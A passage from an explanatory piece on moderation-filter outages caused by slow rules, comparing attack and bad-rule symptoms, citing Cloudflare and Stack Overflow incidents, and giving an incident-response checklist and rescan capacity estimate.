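| Timeouts per account | Concentrated in a few accounts | Spread widely | Spread widely, mostly in the queue |
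| Content passed unchecked | Slow posts first, then others | Many users' posts, from the time of the release | Rises and falls with traffic |

These patterns can mislead. An attacker can use many accounts, and a bad rule can run for months before someone posts text that triggers the slowdown, as happened at Stack Overflow. Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack both in 2019 and in November 2025. In 2025, the network kept failing and recovering because either a good or a bad data file could go out every five minutes, and the separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. Disabling the suspected rule on one machine is a quick test. If processor use there returns to normal under the same traffic, the rule is at least part of the cause.

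Monitoring also needs limits. During the November outage, Cloudflare's debugging tools used so much processor time collecting error details that they slowed responses further.

### Responding to an incident

1. Stop all rule releases, note the time, and list the latest changes, including changes to configuration and data files.
2. Save some of the slow posts and the version of the rules that checked them. Store the posts where no other program will try to process them.
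3. Roll back the suspected change or disable the rule. If the slow posts come from a few accounts, restrict those accounts too.
4. Kill the searches that are still running.
5. If this fails, turn off the affected stage and apply the policy for unchecked content that the team chose in advance.
6. Test the repair on a small share of traffic. Cloudflare did this in one city, after moving its paying customers' traffic elsewhere, and checked both that the suspected rule was the cause and that the rollback worked.
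7. Turn the stage back on gradually, with limits on retries and on how fast the queue drains.
8. Rescan the content that passed unchecked.
9. Turn the slow posts into regression tests.

Rescanning can be a large job. If the example service ran without its filter for 45 minutes, it would have to check 500 × 45 × 60 = 1.35 million posts. Ten workers are normally free. Five of them could rescan 250 posts a second and finish in an hour and a half, leaving the other five as spare capacity for new posts. Discord's engine suits this arrangement because it can run checks that somebody is waiting for before background work.

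The rescan should start with posts that reached their own limit, since they are the most suspicious, and it should run them in the slow pool. Posts that many people are viewing should come next. The service should check the version that people saw, since an author can edit a harmful post before the rescan reaches it. Deleting a post doesn't undo all of its effects, so the service may also have to warn people who received a dangerous link or reverse an AI agent's payment.

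A failing filter can also block harmless posts, so a moderation team should recheck the posts blocked during the incident and restore the harmless ones. A similar failure occurred in November 2025, when part of Cloudflare's network gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors.
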